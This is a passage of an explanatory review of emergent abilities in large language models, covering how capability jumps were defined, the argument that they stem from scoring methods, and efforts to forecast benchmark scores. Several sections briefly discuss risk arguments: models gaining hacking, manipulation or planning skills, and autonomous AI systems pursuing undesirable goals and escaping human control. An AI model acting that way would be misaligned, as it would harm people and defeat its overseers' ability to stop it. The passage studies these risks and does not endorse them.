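# Emergent capabilities in large AI models and what their absence implies for risk

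## What an emergent capability is and why it was linked to danger

An emergent capability of an AI model, also called an "emergent ability", is something that larger models can do and smaller ones cannot, and that nobody would have predicted from the smaller models' results. The idea became prominent after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered published results on tasks such as three-digit addition, where language models had scored near zero or no better than guessing until they passed a certain size. If arithmetic could appear this way, perhaps harmful capabilities could too. The University of Bath's press statement *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), about a study by researchers at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt, made the reverse inference, citing the absence of emergent reasoning as a reason to call language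 models safe. Whether either inference holds depends a good deal on what "emergent" means.

### How a language model is trained and used

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks. They consist of many simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) describe the training task as predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across huge amounts of text. Training starts from random weights. For each passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program then slightly adjusts all the weights in the direction that would have made the real next token more probable. Nobody writes rules for addition or French grammar. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík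 (2025) concludes that researchers can describe exactly what each unit does and still be unable, in practice, to say what the whole network will be able to do.

*Loss* measures how bad a model's predictions are. The loss on a single token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave one tenth, the loss is 2.30. A model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text.

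*Scale* refers to the size of a model and of its training: the number of parameters (chiefly the weights), the amount of training data, and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. These measures tend to rise together, but not always. Wei and colleagues note that two DeepMind models, Chinchilla and Gopher, used similar amounts of training compute, though Chinchilla had only a quarter as many parameters.

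A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how loss falls as scale grows. The simplest form is a power law, *L* = *aC*⁻ᵇ, where *C* is training compute and *a* and *b* are fitted to existing models. If *b* is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Real loss curves follow such formulas very well, over more than seven orders of magnitude in some of the work that Wei and colleagues cite. But the formula predicts only a model's loss, not whether the model can do a particular task such as addition.

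A *base model* has been trained only to predict the next token. When asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with another quiz question, since quiz questions often come in lists. *Instruction tuning* is further training on pairs of instructions and good answers, after which the model answers "Paris".

People use either sort of model through a prompt, the text it responds to. A few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples of the task, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. Given the prompt "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a capable model will usually produce "maison", although its weights have not changed and nobody trained it on that exercise. This is called *in-context learning*. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) observe in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that in popular accounts "emergent abilities" often means only in-context learning.

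### The 2022 definition and where it came from

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They claim that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending a scaling law from the smaller models. They also claim that performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance, a pattern they call a "phase transition", a term borrowed from physics. They note that the threshold for an ability is not fixed. Instruction tuning, for example, at first seemed to help only models of about 68 billion parameters or more, but another group soon obtained similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

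The idea of emergent capabilities traces back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and work out the rest. *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022) gives the example of chemistry, which is subject to the laws of physics but which nobody could infer from a knowledge of physics. In *Is Complexity Physics?* (1991), Anderson looked back on the essay and described "emergent" as an old philosophical term for "properties that do not preexist in a system or substrate".

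The idea reached language-model research through Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. His 2022 post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* defined emergence as qualitative change that arises from quantitative increases in scale, and Wei and colleagues adapted this general definition. Anderson compared a whole with its parts, but Wei and colleagues compare a large language model with a small one of the same kind, which is not a component of the large one. Their claim is about extending a trend. It is easier to test than Anderson's claim but much less deep.

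Krakauer and colleagues object that emergence in complexity science has never required an abrupt change. It requires a new, more compact description of the system that still predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics describes water without tracking molecules. They would reserve the word for cases where a network has formed such compact representations internally. Berti and colleagues agree that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. This seems right as a point about the word, but it matters less for risk, because a model that could plan a cyberattack would be no safer for doing it without compact internal representations.

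### Sharpness and unpredictability

A more useful complaint is that the 2022 definition combines qualitative change with sharpness, though a change can be qualitative without being sharp. Steinhardt's post used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes with scale and "phase transition" for the sharp cases. Uranium is a sharp case because a little does nothing special, but enough of it packed densely together gives a nuclear reaction. Specialisation is also a qualitative change that comes with scale, but it happens gradually.

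How sharp a change is doesn't determine how predictable it is. Water at sea level boils abruptly at a known temperature, 100 °C, and physicists can calculate the critical mass of uranium before anyone assembles it. Air temperature changes smoothly, but nobody can predict what it will be at noon three weeks from now.

In *Emergence*, a physicist's survey of the concept across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) separates the two disputed properties, discontinuity and unpredictability, from novelty, which he takes to be the defining property of emergence. The density of a fluid jumps as it passes from liquid to gas, but he counts the difference as one of degree because another route between the two states changes every property smoothly. Glasses, by contrast, acquire new properties through a gradual crossover. He also distinguishes discontinuity, which an observer can measure in the system, from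 unpredictability, which depends partly on the investigator, since one person may be surprised by what another expected.

For language models, the distinction between sudden and unexpected abilities matters in practice. A developer could prepare for an ability that jumped from nothing to competence if someone had worked out beforehand the model size at which this would happen. But an ability that grew steadily with every model would still come as a surprise if nobody had thought to measure it.

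It also shows a small gap in the definition's reasoning. Wei and colleagues write that emergent abilities are absent from small models and "thus" cannot be predicted by extrapolation. If the small models all score at chance, extrapolating from their scores does predict chance at every larger size. That rules out one method of prediction, but measuring something else about the small models might work better, and Krakauer and colleagues are right to ask what "cannot be predicted" means.

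### The argument from emergence to danger

The worry about dangerous abilities is slightly older than the 2022 definition. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, writing from the AI company Anthropic, set out much of it some months earlier, and others have extended it since. In outline:

1. As models grow, they gain abilities that smaller models lacked and that nobody could predict from the smaller models.
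2. Some abilities of this kind could be hazardous, such as long-term planning, hacking or the manipulation of people.
3. So a larger model might be dangerous, and its developers might have no warning.

Ganguli and colleagues argue that loss can be predictable even when particular abilities are not, much as seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the weather on any one day. A single task makes up a tiny part of everything a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely changes. Their examples, which included arithmetic and programming, were harmless, but they add that harmful abilities may also emerge at scale and may be difficult to anticipate.

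Scaling laws give developers a reason to keep building bigger models, even though the laws don't predict which specific abilities those models will have. They make the general return on a bigger model predictable, which lowers the risk of investing in one. Developers may also discover new abilities after training, because a model accepts any text as input and some abilities stay unknown until a user asks for them. For example, the makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, built it on GPT-3, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

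In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, later published in *Science*), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues write that unforeseen capabilities appear "without explicit programming" and that people often discover them only after a model's release. They want developers to test for capabilities including long-term planning, social manipulation and hacking. Their larger fear is that people will lose control of autonomous systems that pursue undesirable goals, and such skills would make those systems hard to stop.

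People who expect hacking to emerge as arithmetic did are reasoning mostly by induction. *More Is Different for AI*, the introduction to Steinhardt's series of posts, argues that machine-learning systems have changed qualitatively with scale before and that people should therefore expect more such changes. That is reasonable, but it does not show that planning or manipulation will behave like three-digit addition, and much of the argument depends on the words "could" and "might". It establishes only a possibility, which may be enough to justify testing models carefully but is much too little to support a probability of catastrophe.

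*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI hazards, describes unpredictability as amplifying every other risk, because institutions that underestimate progress prepare too late. This can happen without a sudden jump in capability if forecasts are too low. Wei and colleagues also warned against putting too much weight on whether a risk is labeled emergent. Some risks, such as a model's tendency to produce toxic text, can grow with scale and matter whether or not they fit the definition of emergence.

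### The argument from no emergence to no danger

The reverse argument starts from a null result, that is, a study that did not find what it looked for. The University of Bath's statement puts it roughly like this:

1. Tests have found no emergent complex reasoning in large language models.
2. The feared harms, above all the existential ones, need complex reasoning and planning.
3. So the evidence does not support the fear.

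The first step rests on the researchers' claim that in-context learning, combined with memory and skill with language, accounts for what the models can do. The second step comes from their summary of the opposing view. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author at Bath, says the fear is that bigger models will solve problems nobody can currently predict and so might acquire "hazardous abilities including reasoning and planning".

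The statement contains at least two versions of the conclusion. In the bolder one, language models "pose no existential threat to humanity", they remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe", and regulation based on perceived existential threats would be premature. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research from Darmstadt, is more careful: "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". She says the evidence does not support the emergence of the particular thinking skills that people had tied to particular threats. Her version means that the case for those threats has not been made, whereas showing that the case is false, as the bolder version claims, would take far more than a failure to find something.

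The first argument is also about how abilities develop, while the second is about whether a particular ability is present at all. Someone could conclude that abilities never jump and still think a future model dangerous, because a model that learned to plan gradually could still plan. Its developers would have had very valuable warning, but that alone wouldn't make the model safe. Someone could also accept that the tested models had no emergent reasoning and still worry about harms that don't require it, or about models that nobody had tested yet.

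### Four questions for the evidence

The first step of the argument for danger claims that abilities jump as models grow and that no one can forecast an ability before training the model that has it. These claims need separate evidence, because a change can be sudden but predictable, like water boiling, or gradual but hard to predict, like next month's weather. Evidence for the first claim must also show that the jump doesn't come from the way researchers score the models.

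Both arguments also depend on a premise about harm. To assess it, we need to know which harms require advanced reasoning or planning, and which of those would be worse if the ability appeared suddenly. The label "existential threat" is too broad to help here, because the skills a lone criminal would want from a model may have little in common with those a model would need to escape human control.

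Finally, the Bath statement uses tests that found no emergent reasoning to conclude that language models in general, including larger future ones, are safe. Bengio and colleagues hold that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model that lacks an ability in one setting may show it in a slightly different one, or after further training. If they are right, the strength of a null result depends on how thoroughly the model was tested.

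## Benchmark scores across model sizes, and the effect of the scoring method

The 2022 claims about sudden jumps were based on results from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers tested models of several sizes on a benchmark and plotted the scores against training compute, on an axis where each step meant ten times as much compute.

### Arithmetic, exam questions and chain-of-thought prompting

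The best-known example is GPT-3's arithmetic. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers tested versions of the model on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. Only an exactly correct answer counted. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, got 100% of two-digit additions right and 80.2% of three-digit ones. The next largest, with 13 billion, solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and everything else less than 10% of the time. The researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. Wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was attempting a calculation and not just recalling answers.

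Wei and colleagues used a similar arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. GPT-3 scored close to zero on it until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, the amount used for the 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until about 10²³ FLOP. In OpenAI's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 still got more than nine in ten three-digit additions wrong, so Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* overstates the change at that size when it likens it to the flip of a switch.

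Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics. Random guessing scores 25%. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing on average, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. But they had few models to compare. The two largest Gopher models they list differ in training compute by a factor of more than 40, and the whole rise happened somewhere between them.

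Wei and colleagues also counted prompting techniques as emergent if they helped only large models. In chain-of-thought prompting, the worked examples include intermediate steps, and the model then writes out its own steps before answering. On mathematical word problems, this improved LaMDA's performance over ordinary prompting only when training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP.

Other tasks showed similar jumps, but most did not. Two members of the team sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by hand and listed 67 with a jump and 58 with smooth improvement. On most of the others, no model beat chance or the scores followed no clear pattern. A task's subject didn't reliably predict its group. Arithmetic and mathematics tasks had relatively few jumps, although they included the most famous one.

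Scale was not the only cause. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA had failed, although it was less than half their size and had used less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons, but nobody had run the very expensive experiments needed to separate them.

### The Word in Context case

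The Word in Context benchmark, introduced in *WiC* (2018), had looked like evidence that scale would not be enough. Each question gives a model two sentences that share a word, and the model must decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "bank" has different meanings in a sentence about a river and one about a loan. Guessing scores 50%.

GPT-3 scored 49.4% on Word-in-Context (WiC), which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even with 32 worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI's researchers tried several other phrasings, but none helped much. Model size did not seem to be the obstacle, because BERT-Large, a far smaller model, scored 69.6% after training on the task.

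*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* suggests that GPT-3's architecture may explain its failure. GPT-3 processes text in one direction, so its processing of each word can draw only on the words before it. BERT is bidirectional and uses the words on both sides. A bidirectional design might well help with tasks that involve looking back and comparing two passages, and GPT-3 was also weak at judging whether one sentence implied another. The paper proposes a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size as a promising next step. Chinchilla, another one-directional model, trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, later failed the test too.

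Google then tested PaLM, which also processes text in one direction. Performance rose significantly between the 62-billion-parameter version, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the 540-billion-parameter version, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens, so the main difference between them was size. Processing text in one direction was therefore not the barrier it had been suspected to be.

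Having about as many parameters as PaLM's 540 billion was evidently not sufficient for the ability to appear, and the prompt mattered as well. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that its 530-billion-parameter model scored 51.25% with one worked example and 58.46% with several.

Much smaller models can now do this kind of task. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) wrote new items in the style of the original benchmark, to reduce the chance that models had memorised them. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters got 75.1% right, and one with 8 billion got 59.1%. Both were instruction-tuned, unlike GPT-3. The test is also noisier than its yes-or-no format suggests. Human annotators reviewed 140 answers that had been marked wrong and agreed with the model on 76 of them. Many disagreements were about how finely to divide meanings,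 such as whether a sports club and a decision-making body are both "clubs" in the same sense.

This history is a problem for anyone using a failed test as evidence of safety. Competent researchers had a flat result, a reasonable explanation for it, and a smaller model of a different design that could do the task, yet simply training a larger model overturned their explanation. This is only one case, though, and dozens of BIG-Bench tasks stayed at chance even for the largest PaLM, so a flat curve was not a sign that a rise was coming soon.

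### How steady improvement can look like a jump

In 2023 three researchers at Stanford offered a different account of the jumps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that a model family can improve steadily while the scoring method makes the improvement look abrupt. Their argument starts from loss. Suppose that a model's loss per token on some task follows a scaling law,

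loss = (*N*/*c*)^α,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and α is negative, so that loss falls as the model grows. Since loss is −ln *p*, the probability of the correct token is *p* = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose that a correct answer consists of *L* tokens and that the scoring gives a point only if all of them are right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the whole answer is right with probability

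*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^*L*.

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |

The model gets two more tokens right per answer in each successive row, but the share of perfect answers barely rises at first and then rises sharply.

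A small test makes the improvement look even more abrupt. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times in ten. The three models might score 0, 3 and 35, and a researcher could easily conclude that the first had no ability, although it was getting half of the tokens right.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. A model that fails to carry a 1, for instance, may get two digits wrong as a result. They use the formula as an approximation, and it fits GPT-3's addition results surprisingly well.

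Berti and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition at roughly 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Under the formula, −ln(score) equals *L* times the loss, so it should fall in proportion to the loss whatever the value of *L*. It was about 4.6 for the smallest model and 2.5 for the middle one. With the smallest model's exact size of 6.7 billion parameters, these values imply that loss on the answers was falling roughly as *N*^(−0.9). Extending that trend to 175 billion parameters gives a score of about 79%, very close to the 80% the model achieved.

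This calculation was made after the results were known, and it covers only one task. Rounding in the 1% figure alone could put the result anywhere from about 71% to 87%. The calculation also requires a test large enough to distinguish 1% from zero. Still, it shows that an apparently sudden jump can lie on a smooth and quite predictable curve.

Exact scoring can explain why the smaller models looked incapable of addition, but not why GPT-3 got better at it so quickly. In the formula, requiring a longer answer moves the rise to larger models but does not make it any steeper on a logarithmic axis. The steepness comes from how quickly the loss falls. If loss falls as *N*^(−0.9), a tenfold increase in parameters cuts it to about an eighth, which is far faster than loss on general text usually falls.

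### Scores that give partial credit

If exact scoring creates the jumps, a method that gives partial credit should remove them. For arithmetic, Schaeffer and colleagues use *token edit distance*, the number of token insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. On average this is approximately *L*(1 − *p*), so it falls in a straight line as *p* rises. In the ten-token example, it falls from 5 to 3 to 1.

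Multiple-choice questions need a different treatment because the model makes only one choice. The usual method gives one point if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability, and zero otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.40 to 0.49 gains nothing, but a further rise to 0.51 earns the full point.

The *Brier score* uses the probabilities themselves. With two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct option, averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. The three probabilities above would give 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24, with no jump as the probability passes 0.5.

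Even with a threshold on each question, a benchmark's average score rises sharply only if many questions cross the halfway mark at about the same model size. If they cross it at different sizes, the average rises gradually.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their account on arithmetic, using the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered publicly. They asked for products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers, and scored the same outputs by exact match and by edit distance. For answers of four or five digits, scores rose sharply with model size under exact match and more gradually under edit distance. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model got some answers exactly right, and accuracy fell with answer length approximately as *p*^*L* predicts.

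This is good evidence that some scores that appeared to be zero were not. The evidence that performance improves smoothly with size is weaker, because the experiment tested only four models and none had between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Berti and colleagues object that the plots of the larger tests use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as one from 0.01% to 0.1%. For someone who needs correct answers, the first is a much larger improvement. They also point out that edit distance does not measure the numerical size of an error. If the correct sum is 9724, an answer of 2724 has one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

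In their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published BIG-Bench results. If jumps in scores came from the models and tasks, they should appear under any reasonable scoring method. The hand-labelled cases of jumps involved only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and more than 92% came from two of these, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. When the researchers re-scored LaMDA's answers on some multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

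The 92% figure would be more informative next to the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics, because most of the jumps will probably appear under whichever metrics are used to score most of the tasks. Berti and colleagues add that the rescoring removed jumps on only three LaMDA tasks.

Berti and colleagues also criticise the "emergence score" that Schaeffer and colleagues used in the same analysis. The score divides the gap between the highest and lowest results by a typical change from one model size to the next. Berti and colleagues say that Schaeffer's team set the cutoff at 100, which they consider too strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, though most people would probably call the last step a jump.

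Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench offers many chances to find a jump in scores by luck, because it has about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, or roughly 88,000 combinations.

For the third test, they tried to produce jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the score rose sharply. Other networks showed the same effect when they earned a point only for classifying every image in a group correctly. In AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Brando Miranda describes this as the reverse of the language experiment because it goes from a soft metric to a harsh one. The other two tests matter more, since this one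 proves only that scoring can create a jump, not that it created the ones in language models.

### What a smooth curve leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had already looked into this possibility in their 2022 paper. They took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped and measured loss on the correct answers. On all six, loss improved with size among the small models while their scores stayed near chance. Both groups therefore agree that small models were improving in a way the scores didn't show. But Wei and colleagues add that they couldn't tell from the loss curves at what size the scores would start to rise.

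On multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that as models grew, loss improved for the wrong options as well as the right one. They attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. The losses for right and wrong options separated only at a certain model size, which was where accuracy rose.

A model that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones on a two-option test, but always puts 99% probability on one option, will be right half the time, with an average loss of about 2.3 and a Brier score of about 0.49. A larger model that puts 50% on each option has a loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25. Both measures are much better for the larger model, even if it is equally unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Smooth improvement in these measures may therefore come partly from something other than the ability being tested, a problem that later work on forecasting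 multiple-choice scores had to address.

Partial credit did not remove every jump either. Wei and colleagues rescored three tasks that require written answers with all the metrics BIG-Bench supplied, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which compare a model's text with a reference answer. The jumps remained under every metric. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that scores can still rise sharply under a metric that gives partial credit. BLEU, for instance, multiplies the match rates for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, so an answer with no matching four-word run can score zero however many of its words are right. Their simulations show sharp rises for both BLEU and a version of ROUGE.

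That reply seems right. It weakens one of the examples that Berti and colleagues use against the Stanford team, a jump in French-to-English translation measured by BLEU. It does not cover BLEURT, or the jumps that other researchers have found under continuous metrics. For example, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports them on MMLU, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports them across repeated training runs.

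In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to critics, Jason Wei describes a task, converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling, on which even the loss drops below its earlier trend at about the model size where the score rises. He also mentions tasks on which scores got worse over several model sizes before rising sharply. Steady progress cannot produce that pattern under the *p*^*L* formula, because *p*^*L* never falls while *p* is rising.

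Wei accepts that the curves would probably look continuous if someone trained models at every intermediate size, but he points out that developers don't do this. Each PaLM model was about eight times as large as the one before, and a developer who has only the flat part of a curve cannot predict the rise from it. He contrasts this with loss, which OpenAI could predict for GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

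The two sides are therefore closer than the word "mirage" suggests. Sanmi Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, replied in the same article that the Stanford paper doesn't explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and that the abilities remain unpredictable in this sense. Wei argues that a smooth substitute for an exact score would be very valuable if it could predict that score, but he had not seen substantial evidence of one that did. The addition example suggests that such predictions are sometimes possible, but it does not show that anyone could have made them across hundreds of tasks without knowing beforehand which formula would fit.

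Whether emergent abilities appear suddenly remains an open question in recent accounts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces them as sudden, then describes the suddenness as contested.

### When only complete success counts

The disagreement is partly about what a benchmark should measure. Miranda defends partial credit by comparing it with a school exam, where a pupil who forgets to carry a 1 still earns some marks, because one slip doesn't show that the pupil can't do arithmetic. Wei answers that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has little use for 37. Both positions are reasonable, because partial credit is better for tracking what a model is learning, while exact scoring is better for deciding whether to rely on its answers.

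For dangerous abilities, exact success may often be what matters. The computer scientist Boaz Barak illustrates the general point in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from almost nothing to almost certain. The hurdle is a real threshold, not an artefact of measurement. Barak adds that many real tasks require several things to go right in sequence, and that people often don't know how to break such a task into parts before someone has solved it, so they have no obvious way to give partial credit.

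The same mathematics applies to the steps of a plan as to digits. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the longest task a model can complete at least half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. This is about 7 steps when *p* is 0.9, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy on short tasks, which look like a slowdown on ordinary benchmarks, can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. A developer who tracks only single-step accuracy might think little had changed when it rose from 99% to 99.9%.

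Suppose that a cyberattack needs ten steps and that any mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right half the time would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, and one that gets each step right nine times in ten would succeed about one time in three. Even if accuracy on each step improves steadily, the chance of a successful attack grows more than 300-fold. This jump matters for risk even if it results from all-or-nothing scoring, because that scoring measures whether the attack works.

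Real attacks are usually less strict than this. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also finds that accuracy per step does not stay constant over long tasks, and that models may correct their own mistakes. An attacker may be able to try again after a failure, or a skilled person may repair a plan that is mostly right. Either would make an imperfect model more dangerous than expected from its exact score, and the danger would rise earlier and more gradually. But if a failed step alerts the defenders, the strict calculation may be nearly right. Whether a smooth increase in skill leads to a sudden increase in harm therefore depends on the task and on how serious its mistakes are.

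Some public claims about the Stanford work went well beyond the paper itself. *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says readers need not worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). It quotes Rylan Schaeffer as saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues write that they are not claiming large language models cannot display emergent abilities. They claim only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. They could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which supplied several of the best-known examples, including Word in Context. They also allow that some abilities might really appear abruptly while others only seem to.

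Even when the probability of a correct step rises steadily with model size, developers get advance warning of a capability only if they have chosen the right task, measured it finely enough in small models, and worked out how that measurement relates to success on the whole task.

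## Attempts to forecast abilities before a larger model is trained

Fitting a smooth curve to known results is much easier than predicting a larger model's result. Someone who already has the large model's score can pick the formula and scoring method that make the rise look orderly. A forecaster has only the scores of smaller or earlier models, and several formulas may fit those equally well. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, fitted three curves to one model's early-training scores on HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. All three fitted the early scores well. By the end of training, about 18 times further on, the best curve was off by 0.3 percentage points and the worst by more than 10.

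The problem is worse when the small models score near zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a standard S-shaped curve to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, but the model scored 12%. So a forecast can overestimate an ability as well as miss one.

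### From a model's probabilities to its score

The three researchers who wrote the 2023 "mirage" paper returned to the subject in 2024 with a larger team. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) looks for the point between loss and a multiple-choice score at which predictability disappears. The team tested five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score followed training compute. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score rose whenever compute did.

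The calculation starts from the log-likelihood of the right answer, which is the model's loss on that answer with the sign reversed. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between this log-likelihood and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting the log-likelihood to a probability keeps the models in the same order, so the correlation does not change.

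The scoring program then divides the right answer's probability by the total probability of all the listed options. After this renormalisation, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Finally, the program gives a point if the right answer has the largest share, which lowers the correlations again.

The trouble comes from the wrong options, because their probabilities also move as models grow. Here is an invented example with four options:

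| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Right answer's share of the total | 40% | 33% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Result | Correct | Wrong |

The larger model is twice as likely to write the right answer, so its loss on that answer has improved. But one wrong option has become six times as likely, and the model now gets the question wrong. The Brier score also gets worse, because it adds up the squared errors on all four options. This is why Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, even though in 2023 it had removed the jumps on some tasks.

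Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts of probability from one wrong option to another don't cancel out over a large benchmark, because they affect accuracy only if one of those options is competing with the right answer. A good forecast might therefore need a separate trend for every wrong option on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which offers some hope, but for any given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

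The study measured correlations on single questions, not forecast error. A benchmark's average score may well be steadier than scores on its individual questions, even if the changes in those scores don't fully cancel out. The explanation also applies only to multiple-choice tests, and few of the tasks that matter for risk take that form.

### How often a simple trend holds

Other researchers have tried to predict benchmark scores from a model's loss on general text. They usually hope that the scores will lie on a straight line after some simple transformation of the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier such study and found a close fit on only 18. On the other 28, as models improved, scores fell, changed direction, rose abruptly, or were too noisy or flat to show a trend.

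The 39% figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, and an S-shaped rise counts as a failure even if a different formula could have predicted it. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many abilities are predictable in general, but it is a good reason to check for a straight line rather than assume one.

The trends also changed with seemingly harmless choices, such as which text was used to measure loss. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers measure their loss on a common sample. When that sample was web text, models trained on two collections called C4 and RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag, but when it was computer code, the C4 models looked clearly better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching the sample reversed which collection looked better.

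Lourie and colleagues then compared two studies that shared ten tasks and found different trends on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose cleanly in one study but changed direction in the other, which used fewer answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study only because that study's models had losses that were too similar. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may overcome these difficulties and that their examples come from just two projects.

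### Loss thresholds and fine-tuning

Two studies from 2024 addressed the harder case, in which the smaller models are still at chance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, compared more than 30 models trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of twelve benchmarks. Scores on the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in each language, stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2.

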